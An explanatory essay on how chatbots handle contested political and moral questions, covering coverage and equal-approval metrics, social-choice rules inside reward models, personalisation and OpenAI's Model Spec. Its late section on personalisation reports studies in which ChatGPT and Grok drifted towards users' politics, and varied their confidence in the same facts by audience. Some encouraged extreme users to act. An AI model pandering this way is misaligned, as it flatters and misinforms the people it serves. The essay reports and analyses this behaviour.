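On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 2/6 = 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. About 66% of participants held one of those two viewpoints, so o4-mini scored 0.66 on a version of the measure that weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters.

The models' average coverage across all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Average coverage would be only 0.69 even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it.

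The unweighted score gives a viewpoint held by one person as much weight as the largest group's. In the death penalty results, the algorithm found nine viewpoints, of which o4-mini covered six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the two viewpoints that Claude covered together accounted for 3.3% of them, or two people, so each must have belonged to a single participant. The weighted score avoids this problem, but it lets a model do well by satisfying the majority.

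A model could also raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also measuring validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold. If people hold six views and an answer lists ten, including five of those six, its coverage is 5/6 (0.83) but its validity is 5/10 (0.5).

Wide coverage and low slant don't always go together, because an answer can seem unslanted by leaving out most of what people think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage on the political questions tended to be those that readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw as more slanted (a correlation of 0.41 in size). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used a language model to estimate participants' ratings of newer models, and Gemini 3 Pro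 had the lowest coverage of all, at 0.19. American readers had judged an earlier Gemini the least slanted of the major models.

Models also cover fewer views once a user has revealed their own, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Someone who mentions opposing the death penalty before asking about it may therefore hear less of the case for keeping it.

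### Maximum equal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on research into mediation to argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much and as equally as possible, and call this "maximum equal approval".

Suppose researchers test five answers to the death penalty question and measure each side's approval of each one on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented.

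| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues for abolition | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gives both sides, but favours abolition | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Gives both sides their best case | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The first step is to find the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The refusal isn't on it, because both sides prefer the answer that presents each side's best case. The other four are on it, because switching from any of them to another lowers one side's approval.

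The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. Here, that is the answer that presents each side's best case. The refusal has no gap, but only because both sides dislike it equally.

If answers could vary smoothly from one extreme to the other, exactly one point on the frontier would have equal approval from both sides, because moving along the frontier always helps one side and hurts the other. In practice, researchers test only a handful of answers and pick the best of them. Stray and colleagues also measured balance by the ratio of the two scores and by the lower of the two, and got similar results.

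They also defend the definition with political philosophy. John Stuart Mill argued that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which supports giving each side its strongest case. John Rawls proposed choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. Someone who didn't know their own side in the death penalty debate would have no reason to want a chatbot that favoured either side.

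The strongest case could also be manipulative, and there is no agreed test for fair persuasion. Stray and colleagues rely on the two sides to check each other. For example, supporters of the death penalty should mark an answer down if it makes their case badly, and opponents should mark it down if it makes that case dishonestly. This check is imperfect because people with strong opinions tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them.

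### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each issue they took ten questions, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against, from Reddit posts and edited them lightly. Five models answered each question in their default manner, in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length in varying order and ended with the trade-offs. This produced eight answers to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 answers.

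Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 meaning neither agreement nor disagreement.

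| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
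| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Default answers from every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's answers pleased both sides about equally on average, but they were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of the issues. On the rest, another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's answers also leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion and a universal basic income, and conservative on others, such as deportation and transgender athletes, and these leans balanced out in the average.

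Approval of the balanced answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. It was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the reader's own side. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers, and its default answers had the largest liberal lean, so a developer could remove much of that lean just by changing the instructions.

The loss of approval was much larger on some issues. Balanced answers about abortion lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and those about moving money from the police to social services lost 14% of liberals'. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin." Such reactions were rare, though. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

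The approval was also fairly mild, since a score of 0.68 falls between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", though closer to "agree". Even answers that argued entirely for the opposing side scored just under 0.5, so participants seem to have been lenient. They were judging replies to a stranger's question in a paid survey, and might be less patient with a chatbot that disagreed with them on a question of their own. Approval was also lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged, as real questions often are.

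The results are more reliable for types of answer than for single answers, because only about 19 people read each answer. The results also apply only to the United States. But the study defined the sides better than most studies do, because it grouped people by their position on each issue. Positions on the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main divide between liberals and conservatives, so a test that compared only Democrats with Republicans could miss that an answer annoyed everyone who supports the death penalty.

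### Objections to equal approval

People can approve of an answer that is false. If the two sides disagreed about where Obama was born, the answer with the most equal approval might leave the matter open. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value for this reason. They expect the method to push models towards accuracy on factual questions, because each side will object to misleading claims by the other, but they haven't tested this. They also argue that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. That may be true of the dispute over whether executions deter murder, where people can point to conflicting studies, but it is a poor reason to treat Obama's birthplace as an open question.

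Another worry is that equal treatment favours whoever already has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that their standard often helps the weaker side, since it gives a group with 20% of the population as much weight as one with 80%. They add that people disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information. These replies are reasonable for a chatbot meant for everyone, but they don't show that equal approval is always right. The researchers accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes make sense.

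Someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size. If an answer has room for four positions, any group with similar views that makes up at least a quarter of the population should get one. This rule is clear and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't account for how good a view is, so a widespread conspiracy theory would qualify and a well-argued position with few supporters might not. They allow exceptions, such as for incitement to violence.

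### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, for several reasons. The political centre is itself a position, so moving an answer to the middle doesn't make it neutral. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares, and staying silent can help whichever side is already stronger. No one can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the model's makers are hidden. Models also learn from biased text and biased raters. Because their answers vary at random, even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased reply.

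The argument about silence applies better to a government or a mediator than to a chatbot, whose users can look elsewhere if it won't discuss the death penalty. The argument about the centre is stronger, because it applies to any test that treats a midpoint as neutral.

But the arguments show only that perfect neutrality can't be achieved. Fisher and colleagues agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. For example, a developer could publish a label describing a model's leanings, like the nutrition label on food. They concede that this wouldn't remove the leanings or their influence on users. Another approach is to let many models with different leanings compete, so that chatbots are balanced as a group even though no single one is. That would work only if people used more than one or knew which way theirs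 leaned.

Stray and colleagues think a model should not try to be neutral by never influencing anyone, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. If a supporter of the death penalty changes sides after learning from a model how many people courts have wrongly sentenced to death, the model has influenced that person without being unfair.

### Principles that opponents can accept

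A developer convinced that the death penalty is wrong might ask why its chatbot should be neutral about it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines.

He begins by doubting that any existing theory contains the whole truth about morality. But even a developer who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument alone, because people who reason carefully still end up with different values, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

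Gabriel borrows from Rawls the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, two people who disagree about the death penalty could both want chatbots to present each side fairly, one because she is confident that her arguments will win, and the other because he fears that his opponents will one day control them.

Gabriel considers human rights the most promising basis for a worldwide consensus, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain support for them. But this consensus covers only some questions. Most people accept that everyone deserves some protection from violence, but they agree much less on what governments must provide. Human rights don't settle the debate over the death penalty either, since many abolitionists think it violates the right to life and many supporters deny this.

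A consensus can also be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. This problem affects every standard based on current opinion. In the United States in 1850, a chatbot designed to win equal approval from both sides would have spent half of every answer about slavery presenting the case for it. Following the evidence wouldn't have fully solved this, because the dispute was largely about values.

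### Where the standards conflict

In a country where 80% of people support the death penalty, a model that matches public opinion would argue for it four times as often as against it. Equal room and equal approval both require the model to put about the same effort into each side. A developer can't match public opinion and also give each side equal effort, although Stray and colleagues note that their formula could be adjusted to reflect the size of each group.

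Covering every view conflicts with winning approval. Adding a position to an answer can only increase its coverage, but it also makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold a different view. Covering all nine viewpoints that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found on the death penalty would be nearly impossible in 150 words.

Following the evidence conflicts with equal approval whenever one side holds a false belief it cares about. A developer who uses both standards must decide which comes first, and the example of Obama's birthplace is a good reason to put evidence first. The chatbot would then state the facts plainly, regardless of which side they please, and use equal approval to decide how to present disputed values.

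This combination works well when the facts are settled. It is harder to apply to the question of whether executions deter murder. A developer who thinks the research is conclusive will have the chatbot report one finding, one who thinks it is weak will have it present two sides, and both could claim to be following the same standard.

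## How conflicting preferences are merged or kept apart

Even after a developer has chosen a standard for good answers, the people who rate the model's answers during training disagree. The usual method pools their ratings into one reward model, which gives each answer a single score for all users. Pooling also determines, usually without anyone discussing it, how much weight a few people with strong preferences get against many with weak ones.

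### 900 mild preferences and 100 strong ones

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the death penalty. Answer A gives only secular arguments, and 900 users slightly prefer it. Answer B draws mainly on religious teaching, and 100 devout users strongly prefer it. Answer C is mostly secular but has a short paragraph on religion. The table shows each user's gain over their least favorite answer, in invented units.

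| Answer | Users who like it best | Gain for each of the 900 | Gain for each of the 100 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 0 | 900 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 8 | 1,340 |

If the developer counts how many people prefer each option, A wins by 900 to 100. If the developer adds up the gains, B wins with a total of 2,000. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group will choose C, because it gives everyone at least 0.6, while A gives nothing to the group of 100 and B gives nothing to the group of 900.

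The total depends on both the minority's size and how strongly its members feel. If the minority makes up a share p of users, B beats A only when the minority's gain per person from B is more than (1 − p) / p times the majority's gain per person from A. This threshold is 4 times for a 20% minority, 9 times for a 10% minority and 99 times for a 1% minority.

When people say in their own words what they want from AI, between 10% and 20% object to bias or to being influenced. If they were a single group, they would have to care between four and nine times as much as everyone else to outweigh them. But people who complain about bias often want opposite changes, so they split into smaller groups, each of which would have to care even more to prevail.

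### What a comparison leaves out

Raters usually pick the better of two answers without indicating how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on customers' choices, the chatbot will mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

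Choices contain some information about the strength of preferences, because people with a weak preference choose less consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the 900 would choose A over B 73% of the time, while the 100 would practically always choose B. A would win 65.8% of all comparisons. If the 100 gained only 5 each from B instead of 20, they would still choose it 99.3% of the time, and A would win 65.9%. The comparisons would look almost the same, but B's total gain would drop from 2,000 to 500, so A would now have the larger total.

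Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this problem is general. Two populations can produce identical comparisons and still differ in which answer benefits them most, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

Asking each rater to compare answers more than once helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. If raters split 50:50 between two answers, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each answer. One choice per person can't separate these cases, but people with strong preferences will be more consistent across several related choices than people without them. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to identify which types of rater a population contains.

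### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 100 raters see three texts on the death penalty. One argues for keeping it, one argues for abolition and one gives both sides. Of these raters, 55 like the case for keeping it best, then both sides, then abolition. The other 45 like both sides best, then abolition, then keeping it. The Borda counts are:

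keep: (55% + 55%) / 2 = 55%

both sides: (45% + 100%) / 2 = 72.5%

abolish: (45% + 0%) / 2 = 22.5%

The balanced text wins, although a majority of raters prefer the case for keeping the death penalty to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring wide acceptability over strong support, and critics complain that it rewards bland answers. It also does not help a small group with strong feelings. Among the 1,000 users, A has a Borda count of 90%, C 50% and B 10%.

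The result also depends on which answers the raters see. If the model had produced nine nearly identical texts in favour of keeping the death penalty, and raters were evenly split between any two of them, each would have a Borda count of 51% and the balanced text would fall to 50.5% and lose, even though no rater's opinion had changed. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so this could easily happen in real training data. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give each answer less weight the more near-copies it has.

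Real reward models can depart from the Borda rule in worse ways. Because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, it can rank an answer that every rater prefers below the alternative. Many developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before training, which discards the size of the majority as well as the strength of raters' preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers should at least find out where raters disagree. Their reward models give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings, and 53% when it was trained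 on both. A developer can take such a drop as a sign of a conflict between raters that a single score would not show.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into joint decisions, offers many alternatives to the Borda rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose among them deliberately. To show how much the choice matters, they give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, called X, Y and Z here.

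| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Z wins under the Borda rule, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. X wins an instant run-off, which removes Z for having the fewest first places and then compares the other two. A majority prefers X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8), so the majority preferences form a cycle. The ranked pairs rule ignores the narrowest majority, X over Y, so Y wins.

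No rule for merging preferences avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a method must copy one person's ranking if it can merge any set of rankings into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders each pair of options only by how people rank that pair.

Conitzer and colleagues propose replacing the single rater with a jury whose members each rank the possible answers. The developer would then merge the rankings before training, using a rule it has announced. A more ambitious version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and uses it to simulate a panel that matches the whole population. The panel could also choose several answers, which the chatbot would list. A simulated panel depends on accurate predictions, and models still imitate some groups much less accurately than others.

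When no single answer wins, another option is a maximal lottery, a random mix of answers that no other answer or mix beats on average. For the 23 voters, the lottery picks X 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a whole model, tuning it against versions of itself until no other model would win more than half of the comparisons.

### Protecting the worst-off group

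In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how pooling preferences affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy for the first rose from 67% to 72%.

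They also tested compatible preferences. Of their simulated raters, 80% wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, and 20% wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A short, positive review would have pleased everyone, but standard tuning produced long, positive ones.

Their alternative, max-min training, sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each. At each tuning step, the software finds the group that the chatbot currently serves worst and adjusts the chatbot towards that group's preferences. The researchers compared this method with standard tuning on ten-to-one data by testing each tuned chatbot against the original model. Judged by the smaller group's preferences, the max-min chatbot's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the standard one's, and it was also slightly higher by the larger group's. GPT-4 judged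 the answers to only 50 prompts, so a single result could be luck, but the smaller group gained in all three pairs of groups tested.

Harder conflicts have no compromise like the short, positive review. For example, no text can satisfy both a user who wants an argument for executions and one who wants an argument against them. Max-min training also ignores group size, so one user who is hard enough to please can decide the answer for the other 999.

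Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a compromise that maximises the total gain while limiting how much any person or group may lose. With the 1,000 users, a developer who required a gain of at least 0.5 for everyone would choose C, and one with no such requirement would choose B. Multiplying people's gains instead of adding them also favours C, because a gain of zero for anyone makes the product zero.

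### How far the result can fall below the best

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average benefit users can lose because a developer sees only comparisons between answers. They measured each user's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average benefit to the average benefit users get. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the average benefit that was possible.

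If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit when there are many possible answers:

limit = (s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

Here s measures how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. For the Borda rule, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion exceeds this limit but is at most the limit's square.

| s | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Ceiling for the Borda rule |
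|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks their favourite, however slight the preference, reveals nothing about how strong that preference is.

The proof uses a population much like the 1,000 users. A small minority gets the full benefit from one special answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a tiny benefit from any answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50:50, so no voting rule can identify the special answer, even with unlimited data.

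Nash learning reaches the limit exactly. Standard tuning can do far worse when the developer adds the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. These results describe the worst possible population for a single prompt, so the loss in a real chatbot could be much smaller. But they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't solve the problem.

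### Whether strength can be compared or faked

Adding up gains assumes that one unit means the same to everyone. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 gives some support for adding. If a group's preferences obey the standard rules for choosing under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it can't establish that a gain of 20 for a devout user is really 20 times a gain of 1 for a secular user.

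A developer could avoid the problem by giving everyone the same scale, with 0 for their least favourite answer and 1 for their favourite. But if A and B were the only choices, the answer preferred by the 900 would score 900 and the answer preferred by the 100 would score 100, so adding up the scores would again only count how many people prefer each answer.

People can also exaggerate their ratings to sway the result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median is 6 in both cases, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But the median also ignores how far the lowest rating is from the others, even when that rating is sincere.

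The same trade-off appears in the manipulation-proof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe. One rule reduces each person's opinion on each question to a vote for one side or the other. Another picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences, so it would choose A 90% of the time for the 1,000 users. Both rules count a gain of 20 the same as a gain of 1.

Rankings don't prevent manipulation either. In the example with 100 raters, the 55 who want to keep the death penalty could pretend to like the balanced text least. Its Borda count would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and their favourite would win with 55%. A paid rater who follows written rules has little reason to do this, but a campaign group could easily ask its members to rate a chatbot's answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters and users may behave strategically once they understand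 how a developer combines their feedback.

Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to choose also gives information about how strong their preferences are. Raters are less likely to distort their response times by accident than their ratings, but a rater who knew the times were being used could deliberately answer faster or slower.

Even honest ratings may be unreliable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that follows the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Most people wouldn't let a fanatic decide what a chatbot says just because the fanatic sincerely cared about it 1,000 times as much as anyone else.

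### Giving different users different answers

Much of this difficulty disappears if users don't all have to get the same answer. Giving A to the 900 and B to the 100 produces a total gain of 900 + 2,000 = 2,900, more than any single answer could. It also avoids having to compare how strongly different users feel.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turned this idea into a training method. The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to several, such as a user who is both young and devout. With enough data, every group's distortion stays within the limit that Gölz and colleagues found, and the distortion approaches 1, the ideal, for a group whose members share a favourite answer.

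They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix. Coffee is an easy case because people rarely mind if others drink a different one. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, which is much more sensitive for religion or politics.

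*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, the model includes every reasonable view in one answer. In distributional pluralism, it gives answers in proportion to public opinion. In steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever perspective the user or the situation calls for. The three give very different results for the 1,000 users.

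| Kind of pluralism | What users get | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone gets an answer like C | 1,340 |
| Distributional | Everyone has a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B | 1,010 |
| Steerable | The 900 get A and the 100 get B | 2,900 |

Distributional pluralism does badly because users get the answer they want only by luck. Researchers have made Overton pluralism easier to build. An earlier system needed several models, each trained on a different community's views, and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to cover several views.

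Steering has the highest total only because the example assumes that the model knows what each user wants and that every perspective is acceptable. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, since few people would want a chatbot to adopt a racist's perspective on request. Steering by broad labels such as "Muslim" or "conservative" can also stereotype people, as can naming only a user's country in the prompt.

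Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that can't agree. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict with one another.

### Answers that differ enough to choose between

A developer has to learn what people prefer before it can merge their preferences or keep them apart, and raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by Meta researchers, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers raters four secular replies, their choices can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

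Researchers surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four replies. For most prompts, two replies reflected opposite ends of a dimension on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as traditional and secular values, and a third was balanced. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. The models' English replies almost all fell on the secular and self-expression side and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

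Drawing four replies from the same model added little variety in values. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a reply with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Asking the model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently write such replies but rarely did so by default.

Training worked much better with the deliberately varied replies. When the researchers tuned models towards one set of values using ordinary replies, the tuned models' answers reflected those values more than the original models' answers only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With varied replies, this rose to between 70% and 90%. Varied replies from one model also worked better than ordinary replies from 21 different models. A language model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the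 experiment shows what models can learn from varied data but doesn't measure how satisfied real users would be.

The researchers then used varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, so researchers could also try to estimate who feels strongly about what, although the dataset doesn't record strength of preference directly.

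### When a chatbot guesses what a user wants

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism because it steers a model towards one user's values. ChatGPT's memory already does this for many people by drawing on their earlier conversations, even when they never asked it to remember them.

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured the political effect of ChatGPT's memory in its November 2026 audit of 160 users. Two models judged the slant of answers given with memory on and off. The questions covered Senate candidates, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers never shared this with ChatGPT.

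ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers asked each question twice in each setting to measure its normal variation. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory did. Memory had the largest effect on questions about news.

The average shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an answer with memory would lean further towards the user's side than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. These results are preliminary, and the evidence for the direction of the shift is weaker than the evidence that memory changes answers at all. The audit may also miss some of the personalisation, because the model can often still see the user's full name and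 rough location when memory is off.

When the default answer leans left, personalising it towards the user's party can make a conservative's answer more neutral and a liberal's more one-sided. For example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for. The judges rated the answer −1.5 (favouring the Democrats) without memory and 0 with it.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found much stronger adaptation over longer conversations. The study had language models play users with various political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for the most extreme users, whom the chatbots sometimes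 encouraged to act on their views in the real world.

These figures are compatible with the audit's much smaller one. The audit measured how far single answers moved, while the other study counted how often a conversation moved even slightly in the user's direction. The simulated users could also reveal their outlook turn by turn, and they may have pushed their views harder than most people do.

The study's more troubling finding is that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking. Steerable pluralism is a good reason to help a devout user think about the death penalty in religious terms, but it is no reason to sound less sure that a vaccine is safe because the user seems to doubt it.

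In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall argues that users should choose a political viewpoint openly instead of having the chatbot guess it. He built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers answers from a menu of labelled perspectives. He also sketches one version that shows two perspectives side by side and another in which users pick a viewpoint before they start. Political groups could write the perspectives themselves, which would reduce the risk of caricature.

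The proposal addresses the secrecy of personalisation, but users might still choose to hear only their own side. Hall cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. He hasn't tested whether people would use his menu, and he suggests companies measure how much it would reduce engagement. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which has its own AI models, but a proposal that might reduce engagement doesn't obviously serve Meta's interests.

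A model with a menu or a memory still needs a default answer, because new users have no history and many people would never open a menu. Some decisions also can't differ from person to person. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules partly on people's preferences about who should receive donated kidneys and food, where giving to one person can mean that another goes without. The developer still has to merge conflicting preferences for these decisions and for every default answer.

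## How developers decide whose preferences count

OpenAI and Anthropic choose default answers mainly through written rules, though developers could use a formal voting rule instead. Company staff describe how a model should behave, train it to match the description and test how closely it does. The companies also ask the public for opinions and sometimes change a model quickly in response to complaints.

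### OpenAI's rules on contested questions

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its public rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise treat questions objectively, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

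Those five values are not enough to work out an answer about the death penalty. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that few people would object to any of them and that they often conflict. He finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

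In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) turned such values into instructions. It told the model to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should say that slavery is wrong.

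The death penalty could be classed with euthanasia or with slavery. Most Americans would probably class it with euthanasia. Many opponents believe executions violate the right to life, so in their view the model should condemn them as it condemns slavery. OpenAI chooses the category before any user asks, and that choice determines whether the model condemns the death penalty.

The rule on balance has a similar gap. A model should make the best case for every significant view, but give more space to views that many people accept or that good evidence supports. Those two standards can conflict. The rule also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and an answer proportioned to Norwegian opinion would look very different from one proportioned to Texan opinion.

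OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample answers, and two of the examples deal with culture. One guards against looking down on non-Western institutions. A user asks what a jirga is, and the approved answer describes a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan that many communities trust, adding that some of its rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer says modern courts should probably replace it. The other example guards against lecturing patriotic Americans. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer is an enthusiastic yes, and the rejected one encourages the user to reflect on marginalised communities.

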